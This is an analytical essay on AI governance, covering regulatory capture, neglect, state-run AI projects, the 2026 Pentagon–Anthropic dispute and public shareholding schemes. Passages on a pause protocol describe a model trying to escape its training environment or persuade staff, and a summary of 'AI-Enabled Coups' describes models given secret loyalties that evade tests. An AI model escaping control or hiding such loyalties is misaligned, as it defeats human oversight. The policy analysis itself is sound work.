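People allege capture much more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) trace many weak claims to Stigler's rule of inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it. Almost every regulation makes someone richer, so anyone who follows this rule will nearly always find a culprit. Carpenter and Moss compare such claims to convicting a man of his father's murder because witnesses heard the two quarrel a few days earlier.

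In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

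- set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended the change and did enough to cause a good part of it.

Proving the charge in the case of the cloud contract would require a comparison with rival bids, evidence that the board had changed its criteria to favour the company, and records of messages or meetings that explain why. The company's billion dollars would not be proof by itself, because the company might have had the only data centre ready in time, or the board might have made a mistake.

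New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find intent hard to prove. Their standard suits a historian or a court better than a founder, who can require the institution's board to publish its contracts as a precaution, without first proving that anyone has captured it.

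Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture by how much harm it does. Suppose a regulation brings benefits worth 10 and costs 4 to run. If an industry's influence destroys 3 of the benefits, the regulation is still worth having, so the capture is weak. If it destroys 7, the public would be better off without the regulation, so the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. For a shared AI system, however, the alternative may be a different controller rather than no system, so even weak capture could be a reason to prefer another governance model.

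Early warnings include staff who move back and forth between the institution and a supplier, decisions that rest on one company's data, and requirements that only one bidder can meet. Moss and Carpenter list many remedies, including public comment on draft rules, independent experts, formal representation for consumers, court review, and officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Most of the support for these remedies comes from case studies of American agencies, several of which resisted industry better than the theory predicted.

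### Neglect

A project can be neglected even when everyone wants it, because each party may leave it to the others. Suppose a safety laboratory would cost 30 and give each of ten states a benefit worth 10. The total benefit is 100, so the laboratory is worth building. But a state that built it alone would pay 30 to gain 10, so none of them does.

Cooperation benefits every state, but each has an incentive to let the others pay. If all ten states shared the cost of the laboratory, each would pay 3 and have a net gain of 7. If only four states built it, each would pay 7.5 and have a net gain of 2.5, while the other six would gain 10 without paying anything. Public AI projects face the same funding problem because they give away much of what they produce.

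Regulation can suffer in a similar way. McCubbins and his co-authors describe American towns that all wanted clean air but feared that the first to impose strict rules would lose its factories to the others. A national regulator could impose the rules on every town at once. Sovereign states have no such regulator, so they usually rely on compulsory dues or conditional promises. If each of the ten states promises to pay 3 only if all the others do, a state that refuses loses its gain of 7. But one stubborn state can threaten to block the project unless the others let it pay less.

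The same reasoning explains why trustees might leave their powers unused. For example, five trustees might be able to dismiss an AI company's board but meet for only one day every three months, have no technical staff and rely on reports that the company writes. A trustee who challenges the board may face months of unpleasant work and a lawsuit, while the benefits go mostly to strangers. Each trustee can also hope that one of the other four will speak up, so ten years might pass without a dismissal.

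This record alone doesn't prove neglect, because a power can work as a threat without being used. An article from the Cato Institute makes this point about Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Many people thought the commission was out of control by 1979, when Congress held hearings and began to restrict it. But years without visible intervention may mean either that overseers are inattentive or that the agency already does what they want. An investigator could distinguish the two by looking for plans that the AI company changed because it expected the trustees to object. It would also help to check whether the trustees had ever asked for documents the company hadn't offered, and whether they could afford a lawyer.

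Other signs of neglect are empty posts, late reports and a staff that stays the same size while its work grows. Trustees with a guaranteed budget and their own engineers can check what a company tells them. A duty to explain inaction also makes it harder for trustees to stay silent. Moss and Carpenter report a proposal under which the White House office that reviews draft regulations would also examine agencies' failures to act. Trustees could similarly publish a yearly list of the times they considered using their powers and decided against it.

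### Hard cases

A service hasn't drifted if legislators openly change its mandate. The ten parliaments could debate the tutoring promise and vote to replace it with medical research, though schools would lose their tutors. The decision might still be foolish, and a company might have bought it, since an industry can capture lawmakers as well as the agency. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, also changed openly, when its members agreed to privatize it. OpenAI's changes of structure are harder to classify, because its leaders announced them openly but defended them as faithful to the original purpose.

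An agency may also agree with an industry for good reasons. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which allocated American radio frequencies, refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. This protected existing stations from competition, and scholars came to treat it as a classic case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the historical record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, partly because it kept costs down. Capture is an unlikely explanation for a decision when the people it supposedly hurt had wanted it.

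Regulators who spend their careers among the firms they supervise may come to share the firms' assumptions, a process James Kwak calls cultural capture. They would honestly deny serving the industry, so their sincerity is weak evidence of independence. One check is to give the same evidence to experts with no ties to the industry and see whether they reach the same conclusion. This may not be possible in frontier AI, where most of the relevant experts have worked for one of a few companies.

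If the companies that a body supervises deliberately weaken it by keeping its budget small, that is capture, even though the result looks like neglect because the inspectors are too few and too busy. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of capture corrosive, and think it is now probably more common than the kind that keeps out competitors. It can begin when the institution is created. Terry Moe, in passages reproduced on adambrown.info, argues that business used political compromise to impose a fragmented structure on the American workplace safety agency. If the budget is small only because a finance ministry cut every budget by 10%, the failure is neglect. Records of who asked for the cut are more useful than its size for telling the two apart.

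The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, fits none of the definitions neatly. Many people blamed the oil industry for capturing it. Christopher Carrigan found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and elected politicians had also pushed it in the industry's direction and given it potentially incompatible aims. An agency that faithfully follows such a mandate hasn't drifted and may not have been captured, so the remedy is a better mandate.

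### How one failure leads to another

Neglect makes capture more likely. According to McCubbins and his co-authors, an agency that can pay for its own research depends much less on well-organised interests than one that can't. Suppose the shared AI service has 20 engineers to check five models, and a decade later the same 20 have to check 50. Each model now gets a tenth of the attention, so the service accepts the suppliers' own test results and borrows their staff to interpret them. The suppliers gain influence over the tests without having to bribe anyone.

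Drift makes capture harder to detect. Once the mission has changed from "free tutoring for every school" to "support for learning", a contract to train the cloud company's employees can count as part of it. Capture can also cause neglect, if a company with influence over the board persuades it to cut the inspectors' budget.

False accusations of capture can do similar damage. Carpenter and Moss complain that critics often follow a casual charge of capture with a demand to abolish the agency. If voters believe that companies run every public institution, governments will find it easier to stop funding those institutions.

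### Insulation and accountability

The usual protection against capture is insulation: putting an institution's leaders and money out of reach of people who want to influence it. Founders can give directors long terms, guarantee the budget and require a large majority to change the charter. Politicians often have their own reasons to insulate an institution. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2000) describes the common theory that leaders who fear losing office insulate their agencies so that their policies will outlast them.

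Insulation also protects directors who have drifted, because the members can't easily dismiss them or reduce their budget. Horn and Shepsle argued that tighter control by today's politicians keeps an agency from drifting but makes it easier for tomorrow's politicians to redirect it. Jonathan Macey replied that careful design can reduce both dangers. He also doubted that slow procedures help much, since delay gives new interest groups time to push for their own changes.

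Whether insulation is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of losing the institution's purpose and how much it reduces the chance of recovering it. In the earlier example, an institution with a 3% yearly chance of loss and a 10% yearly chance of recovery had about a 22% chance of being off course after 25 years. Suppose insulation cuts both chances to 2%. The figure then rises to about 32%. If insulation instead cuts the chance of loss to 1%, with recovery still at 2%, the figure falls to about 18%. Nobody can estimate these chances accurately for an institution that doesn't exist yet, so its founders can't be sure that insulating it will help.

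Some insulation may help an institution adapt as conditions change. A charter that gives each school a fixed amount of computing time could be generous at first and useless ten years later. A model outlined for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* suggests that an autonomous agency can correct such problems when the legislature needs a large majority to act. This works only if the agency uses its freedom to update the rules rather than to pursue its own interests.

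Other remedies conflict too. If several regulators share supervision, a company has to win over all of them, but each may have too few experts to understand the system. Nolan McCarty's research on complex industries suggests that this shortage would make regulators depend more on the companies. Public hearings help prevent drift but would be much too slow if a model had to be shut down within hours.

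Founders can partly avoid the conflict by insulating an institution from some people while keeping it accountable to others. They could give the directors of the shared AI service single ten-year terms that no government can cut short, ban them from working for a supplier afterwards, and still let any school sue for the tutoring it was promised. A court could enforce that promise without controlling the directors' careers. The court would have much less to enforce if the dispute concerned a use of AI that the founders had not foreseen when they wrote the charter.

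## Government ownership and operation

A state that owned and ran a frontier AI system would hold residual control, the power to decide every use the system's founders had not foreseen. It would also write the laws that bind the system and employ the police who enforce them. A private laboratory has to obey a government it doesn't control, but when the government is the operator, the public has to rely on checks inside the state, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and officials who are willing to refuse an order.

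### Routes to state control

The most direct route to government ownership is to take over a company. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, and buying all of Anthropic at its market value of about $2 trillion would cost more than a quarter of annual federal spending. A government could instead start its own project and concentrate the country's researchers and computing power there. Under soft nationalization, it would gain some control over existing companies without buying them or building a new laboratory.

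In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. Other analysts replied that year that a takeover would be impractical because the companies were too large and their laboratories too closely tied to the rest of their business. They expected the government to achieve its aims through lesser measures, such as reporting duties, licences for large training runs and seats on boards. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes an even less formal start, in which a few officials visit each laboratory, ask to follow its progress and say they hope the matter never becomes official.

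So far the second forecast has done better, though Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed yet. By early December 2026 the US government had not nationalized any frontier laboratory, but it had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, persuaded OpenAI to delay a release and barred Anthropic from military work.

### A plan for one American project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts in AI safety and governance for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the most detailed plan for a central project. She examines how to make centralization less dangerous, and takes no position on whether it is likely or wise. In her scenario, the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might do this through the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies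 to accept defence contracts. If the project claimed most of the computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the state had bought no shares in AI companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

The paper says it has four priorities for the project but lists only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people. It should stay able to abandon the race if the evidence shows it can't proceed safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds, including how to use its advantage without violence or threats to other states' sovereignty.

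Hastings-Woodhouse then proposes seven safety features. Most of them address drift, capture or neglect, though she doesn't group them by these failures.

| Feature | What it involves | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports on dangerous capabilities; a protected channel for dissent | Neglect |
| Pause protocols | Risk thresholds that stop work; power for junior staff to halt training | Drift towards speed |
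| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to block training or internal use | Drift, and capture by the project's managers |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Specialist auditors; a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe | Neglect, and capture by the project's managers |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rival states and plans for crises, separate from the developers | Capture by developers who want to go faster |
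| Verification project | Technology for checking compliance with a future treaty | Drift into a race that nobody can leave |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how far they speed up the work | Neglect of human oversight |

Under the proposed pause protocol, a technician who sees a model trying to break out of its training environment contacts a designated colleague, who stops the run. This colleague has no contact with the model, so the model can't persuade them to let the run continue. The technician might then have an hour to justify the pause to the auditors and the risk team. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether training resumes. The President can also order a halt through the same colleague.

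Developers would also need the board's approval before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. Each time, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and win more than a simple majority of the board's votes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board in much the same way as the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The President nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike that board, the AI board could issue binding decisions.

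These features offer little protection against partiality. The board would judge only whether a model is technically safe, while politicians and the wider policy establishment would decide how to use it. The government could therefore use a system that had passed every checkpoint to spy on the opposition. Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly leaves the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, except to recommend planning for an "internal coup", which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That plan would fail if the people attempting the coup already commanded the military.

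The paper also concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more advanced than today's, so following its rules would delay AGI. A government that started the project to beat China would be under constant pressure to relax those rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists how to give such a project "explicitly benign goals" among the questions that need work.

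### The case for a public operator

Security is probably the strongest argument for state operation. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But the government may not have to run the laboratory to provide that help. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project would have more resources for security, but that the government could also protect several projects. A single project might also provoke larger and earlier attacks.

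A public operator would have no shareholders pressing it to skip safety tests. It could also end the race between domestic companies. If three laboratories each fear that the other two will release first, none of them wants to spend six months on extra tests. A single project could apply one set of thresholds without losing customers to a less careful rival. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* adds that fewer developers would reduce the risk of a reckless release or malicious use, and that governments are usually more patient than companies. But it also warns that a race between states with a history of distrust could be worse than one between companies.

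Fear of foreign rivals can lead a government project to rush. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's less cautious decisions. She therefore wants to separate the people who assess foreign rivals from the people who build the AI system.

The public can vote out a government that uses AI badly, but nobody outside a company has an equivalent power over its founder. The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested how well this power works. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, while President Trump opposes binding rules. AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of a backlash that gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives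 and 56 in the Senate.

Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a strong AI law, an override would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Congress can still question company staff under oath, block nominees and attach AI rules to the annual defence bill. Voters therefore have some influence, but it is slow, and each vote they cast also covers everything else the government does.

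### Objections to state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalization and government stakes. He argues that officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, even though some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. He also expects firms to spend their energy pleasing politicians, and cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on political interference and patronage in state-owned companies. Finally, he worries that the United States would lose the private investment and experimentation that made it a technological leader.

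A defender could reply that slower progress is partly intended, since unrestrained competition also rewards companies for risking other people's safety. A state project could preserve some variety by funding competing teams. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate team for each approach to safety, because nobody knows which will work. But all the teams would still depend on one budget, and a bad decision at the top would affect every one of them. With several independent laboratories, one can persist in a mistake without stopping the others from trying something better.

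Thierer's last objection concerns free speech. He fears that officials who control AI would decide what it may output and penalise ideas they dislike. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and Thierer expects officials to apply similar pressure over the output of AI models. He also cites the threat by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licences over coverage of the Iran war.

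The broadcasting example partly undermines Thierer's argument, because private ownership didn't protect the broadcasters from threats. But a private broadcaster can sue, and its viewers can switch to another channel. If the government ran the only frontier system, its critics might not be able to sue or switch to another system. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation, which would leave several companies in place.

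Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. A project that guards its weights from foreign spies would also have good reasons to hide its budget, tests and uses from the public. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Pentagon's inspector general could oversee the project if it took the form of a defence contract. The defence secretary must report the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, but the public version can omit material that might threaten national security. The Pentagon's poor record on ordinary finance looks a lot like neglect, though it doesn't prove fraud. According to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*, the department failed its ninth consecutive annual audit in November 2026 because auditors couldn't get enough evidence to judge its accounts. Its chief financial office sets policies, but congressional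 auditors found no document giving the office the power to enforce them on the Army, Navy and Air Force. An oversight board had been inactive since September 2025.

### Automation and coups

Leaders who want to abuse their power normally need many people to help them. Soldiers have to follow orders, clerks have to process files, and any of them may refuse or tell a journalist. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do this work, a leader depends on fewer people who might refuse.

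Suppose an illegal surveillance programme needs 200 employees, each with a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or reports it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If automation reduces the staff to 10, that chance rises to about 82%. Real employees influence one another, and plotters choose people they trust, so the true figures would differ, but it seems clear that a smaller staff makes refusal or reporting less likely.

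*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. First, leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Second, someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal, and the model might keep that loyalty after other parts of the government adopt it. Third, a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer networks. The proposed defences include training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

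An AI system can refuse orders too, if its developers train it to. But thousands of copies of one model will tend to respond the same way, whereas 200 employees would each decide for themselves. Whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals from every copy at once. Automation would also weaken Hastings-Woodhouse's pause protocol, which relies on technicians to notice a problem and stop the run.

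This remains a forecast, as nobody has yet carried out such a coup. A plotter would still need to control territory, which for now requires people with guns. A company's leaders could also misuse AI, but state operation raises a particular danger because a head of government already commands soldiers and police. If the same person also controls the only frontier system, no outsider has comparable tools to detect or resist abuse.

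### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who may build refusals into a model reached the American courts. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work.

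Courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one as a violation of Anthropic's freedom of speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but considered them legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a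 contractor's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk.

The second ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

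The Pentagon's concern about control was fair, because nobody elected Anthropic's leaders and an army can reasonably refuse to depend on a tool whose maker limits its use. An impartial buyer could have ended the contract and chosen another supplier. The Pentagon went further and restricted what other companies could use in their work for it. If Judge Lin is right about the motive, officials used a security power to punish a critic, which is a clear case of partiality. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation, so the question remains open.

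Anthropic could bring these cases because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. If the state had owned the laboratory, the dispute would have been between an engineer and a superior. The superior could have ordered the engineer to remove the restrictions, and the public might never have heard about it.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal checks on their models, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the checks. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* explains that the agreement is voluntary and seems to have no legal force. By early December the companies had agreed to set up teams for the internal checks and hire the auditors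 by the end of the year. They wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

It is too early to say whether the companies will keep these promises. The Accord treats all six signatories alike, so it shows no obvious favouritism. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation, even though some of the companies asked for it, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports. A steward who leaves the companies to police themselves, against the wishes of most voters, risks being neglectful. The government's restraint here is also odd given its severity towards Anthropic.

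Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which tasks the Force with keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans. These aims will sometimes conflict, and the announcement doesn't rank them. It also gives the Force no stated powers over the companies and mentions people outside the United States only as competitors.

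The Force reports directly to the President and his chief of staff. One of its four leaders comes from the department that blacklisted Anthropic, and Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, also advises the President on AI. An impartial steward would avoid such links, or at least disclose and manage them, though they don't prove capture.

In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include coordinating AI prosecutions and acting as the department's main contact with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open a case. This could prevent duplicated work, but it could also let political appointees learn early about an investigation of a favoured company. There is no evidence that this has happened.

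### Independence at arm's length

Governments have long tried to solve a similar problem in monetary policy. A leader who controls interest rates can cut them before an election to stimulate the economy, even if this causes inflation later. Many countries therefore let a central bank set rates under a mandate from the legislature. Since 1997, the British government has chosen the inflation target and the Bank of England has decided how to reach it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must explain why in an open letter.

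Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that developed countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, with no clear loss of growth. Independence may not have caused the difference, because countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to make their central banks independent. Legal independence also does little where leaders ignore the law. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that it was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation.

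In Turkey, President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and official inflation passed 80% in 2022. Political pressure can also work without dismissals. President Nixon's White House tapes record him pressing the chairman of the US Federal Reserve for easier money before the 1972 election. During the Second World War, the Federal Reserve held down the government's borrowing costs, and it regained its independence only in 1951. Independence therefore seems most secure when leaders can't easily dismiss the people in charge, and least secure in wartime.

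A state AI laboratory could copy some of a central bank's protections from political pressure. Congress could set the permitted uses, appoint a director for a single long term and guarantee the budget. An inflation target would be harder to copy, because no single number shows whether an AI system serves everyone. The laboratory could publish how much computing time each agency received and how many requests it refused, but secrecy might hide the cases that matter most. Lenders quickly demand higher interest when a government bullies its central bank, but nobody would respond that way to secret pressure on an AI laboratory. Although a central bank can cause a recession, an AI laboratory could be misused in ways a central bank can't, such as reading a million private messages for the President.

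Clayton has compared AI with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, worked out risk models with the industry. He was describing technical cooperation rather than independence, and the administration shows little sign of wanting independence. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump announced that the SEC's chairman would soon make companies use the term "super intelligence". The wording of company documents is minor, but a president who announces a regulator's decision in advance would probably announce a state laboratory's decisions too.

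## Public shareholdings in AI companies

A government can also take shares in AI companies and leave their managers in charge of hiring researchers and of training and selling models. The public receives part of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, some influence over who sits on the board. A "golden share" gives the government only a veto over certain decisions.

### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on large AI companies, payable in newly issued stock. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to issue 100 new ones so that the government held half of the 200. Someone who used to own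 10% of the company would then own 5%.

Despite its name, the tax would recur. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, is half owned by the government, and needs another $10 billion for data centres. New investors will pay $10 billion only for shares worth that much. If the company is then worth $110 billion, the government's half is worth $55 billion and the new investors' shares $10 billion. The earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, they would give the government half of every new investment, which is a heavy burden in an industry that constantly needs more capital.

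The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. These include receipts from data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, and models that took at least 10^25 operations to train, about half of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4. A chipmaker or robot manufacturer could therefore owe half its stock without training a model. The full tax would apply as soon as a company crossed the threshold, so a start-up worth $2 billion would owe nothing with AI sales of $199 million but about $1 billion in stock with sales of $201 million.

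The bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. The AI company could not own, finance or belong to a non-AI business, share directors with one or enter a joint venture with one. Alphabet would have to split Google DeepMind from much of the rest of Google. Read literally, the bill would also stop Amazon from keeping its stake in Anthropic, because Amazon has non-AI businesses such as selling groceries. The deadline seems unrealistic, since AT&T took two years to break itself up in the 1980s after agreeing to do so.

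The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund in the Treasury, and a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The President would nominate the seven commissioners only from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply names for the chair and for members representing labour, AI expertise and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply names for the vice-chair and for experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms and could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years or work for one in the five years after leaving.

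The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but the bill doesn't rank these goals. The directors it appointed could put them ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. At the fictional Wexcombe AI, they could vote to delay the model that finds flaws in software until hospitals had repaired their computers, even if a rival took customers in the meantime.

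### The promised dividend

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could initially provide more than $1,000 a person. That figure is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people, but payments of that size would leave nothing for services.

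The $7 trillion is less certain. Half the stock would be worth that much only if the taxed businesses were worth $14 trillion in total, and investors would probably value them less once commissioners could sacrifice profits for other goals. If the total fell to $10 trillion, the payment would fall to about $730. AI share prices are also volatile. Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead* reports that a sell-off on 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, wiped trillions of dollars off the market value of American technology companies.

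A stake in these companies would also provide cash only through dividends or share sales. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, while acknowledging that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Since the fund would receive half of all dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their value, to give it $350 billion. Large American companies usually pay a little over 1%. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person. Some companies would struggle to pay even 1%. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. The fund couldn't easily make up the difference by selling shares, because the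 bill is designed to preserve its holdings.

### Half the shares but not half the votes

The bill would give the fund half of every class of stock, so the fund would hold half the votes even when some ordinary shares carry extra votes. At Wexcombe, it would receive shares matching the founder's 100 votes and the other investors' 90, giving it 190 of the 380 votes.

A single special share is harder to deal with. Suppose Wexcombe's founder instead has one share that always carries 50.1% of the votes, much like the one Anthropic's co-founders control. If the fund received only ordinary shares, it would own half the company but have only 24.95% of the votes (half of the remaining 49.9%), so the founder could outvote it two to one.

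The bill does not cancel such shares, but it overrides any charter limit on issuing stock, so Wexcombe would have to issue a second special share to the fund. If the two special shares split the 50.1% equally, the fund would gain 25.05% and reach exactly half the votes. If the charter reserves those votes for the founder personally, the fund's special share might carry none of them. The bill does not expressly rewrite a company's voting rules, so a court would probably have to decide.

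Even with half the votes, the fund could only block proposals that need a majority, not pass them alone. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, promised the government "equal representation on each company's board", but the bill provides only the seats that the government's shares entitle it to. If a vote for new directors is tied, the existing ones will generally stay. A company could accidentally give the fund a majority by buying back shares. If the fund and private investors each own 100 shares and the company buys back 20 private ones, the fund will own 100 of the remaining 180, or about 56%. Managers would still make most daily decisions about models, because shareholders elect directors but rarely vote on products.

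### Smaller stakes

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth of AI. According to Asianet Newsable, the fund would hold diverse long-term investments, and OpenAI might donate some of its stock to start it. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI discussed giving 5% of its stock and wanted all leading American developers to do the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. The talks were still "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress.

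Such a fund would be much smaller than the one Sanders wants. OpenAI's 5% contribution would be worth about $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American roughly $6. Even if every business in Sanders's $14 trillion estimate contributed 5%, the payment would be only about $100 a year. Unless the shares came with unusual voting rights, the people who now control the companies would still make the decisions.

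| Scheme | Public stake | Influence over decisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of every class of stock | Votes and board seats | Proposed in the Senate |
| OpenAI's plan | Reportedly 5% of each leading developer | Not settled | Talks, with no deal announced |
| Intel stake | Nearly 10% | No board seat; the government votes with the board on most matters | In force since 2025 |
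| U.S. Steel golden share | One special share | Veto over some decisions | In force since 2025 |

A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto a foreign takeover or the transfer of model weights abroad. It would cost little and raise no money. But the Trump administration's use of its veto to keep a steel plant open suggests that the government can soon use a power it obtained for security for other purposes.

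Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, would focus on the board instead. His campaign's AI plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), calls for "Democratic Board Control" through one more than half of the seats. It would also require every frontier laboratory to become a public benefit corporation.

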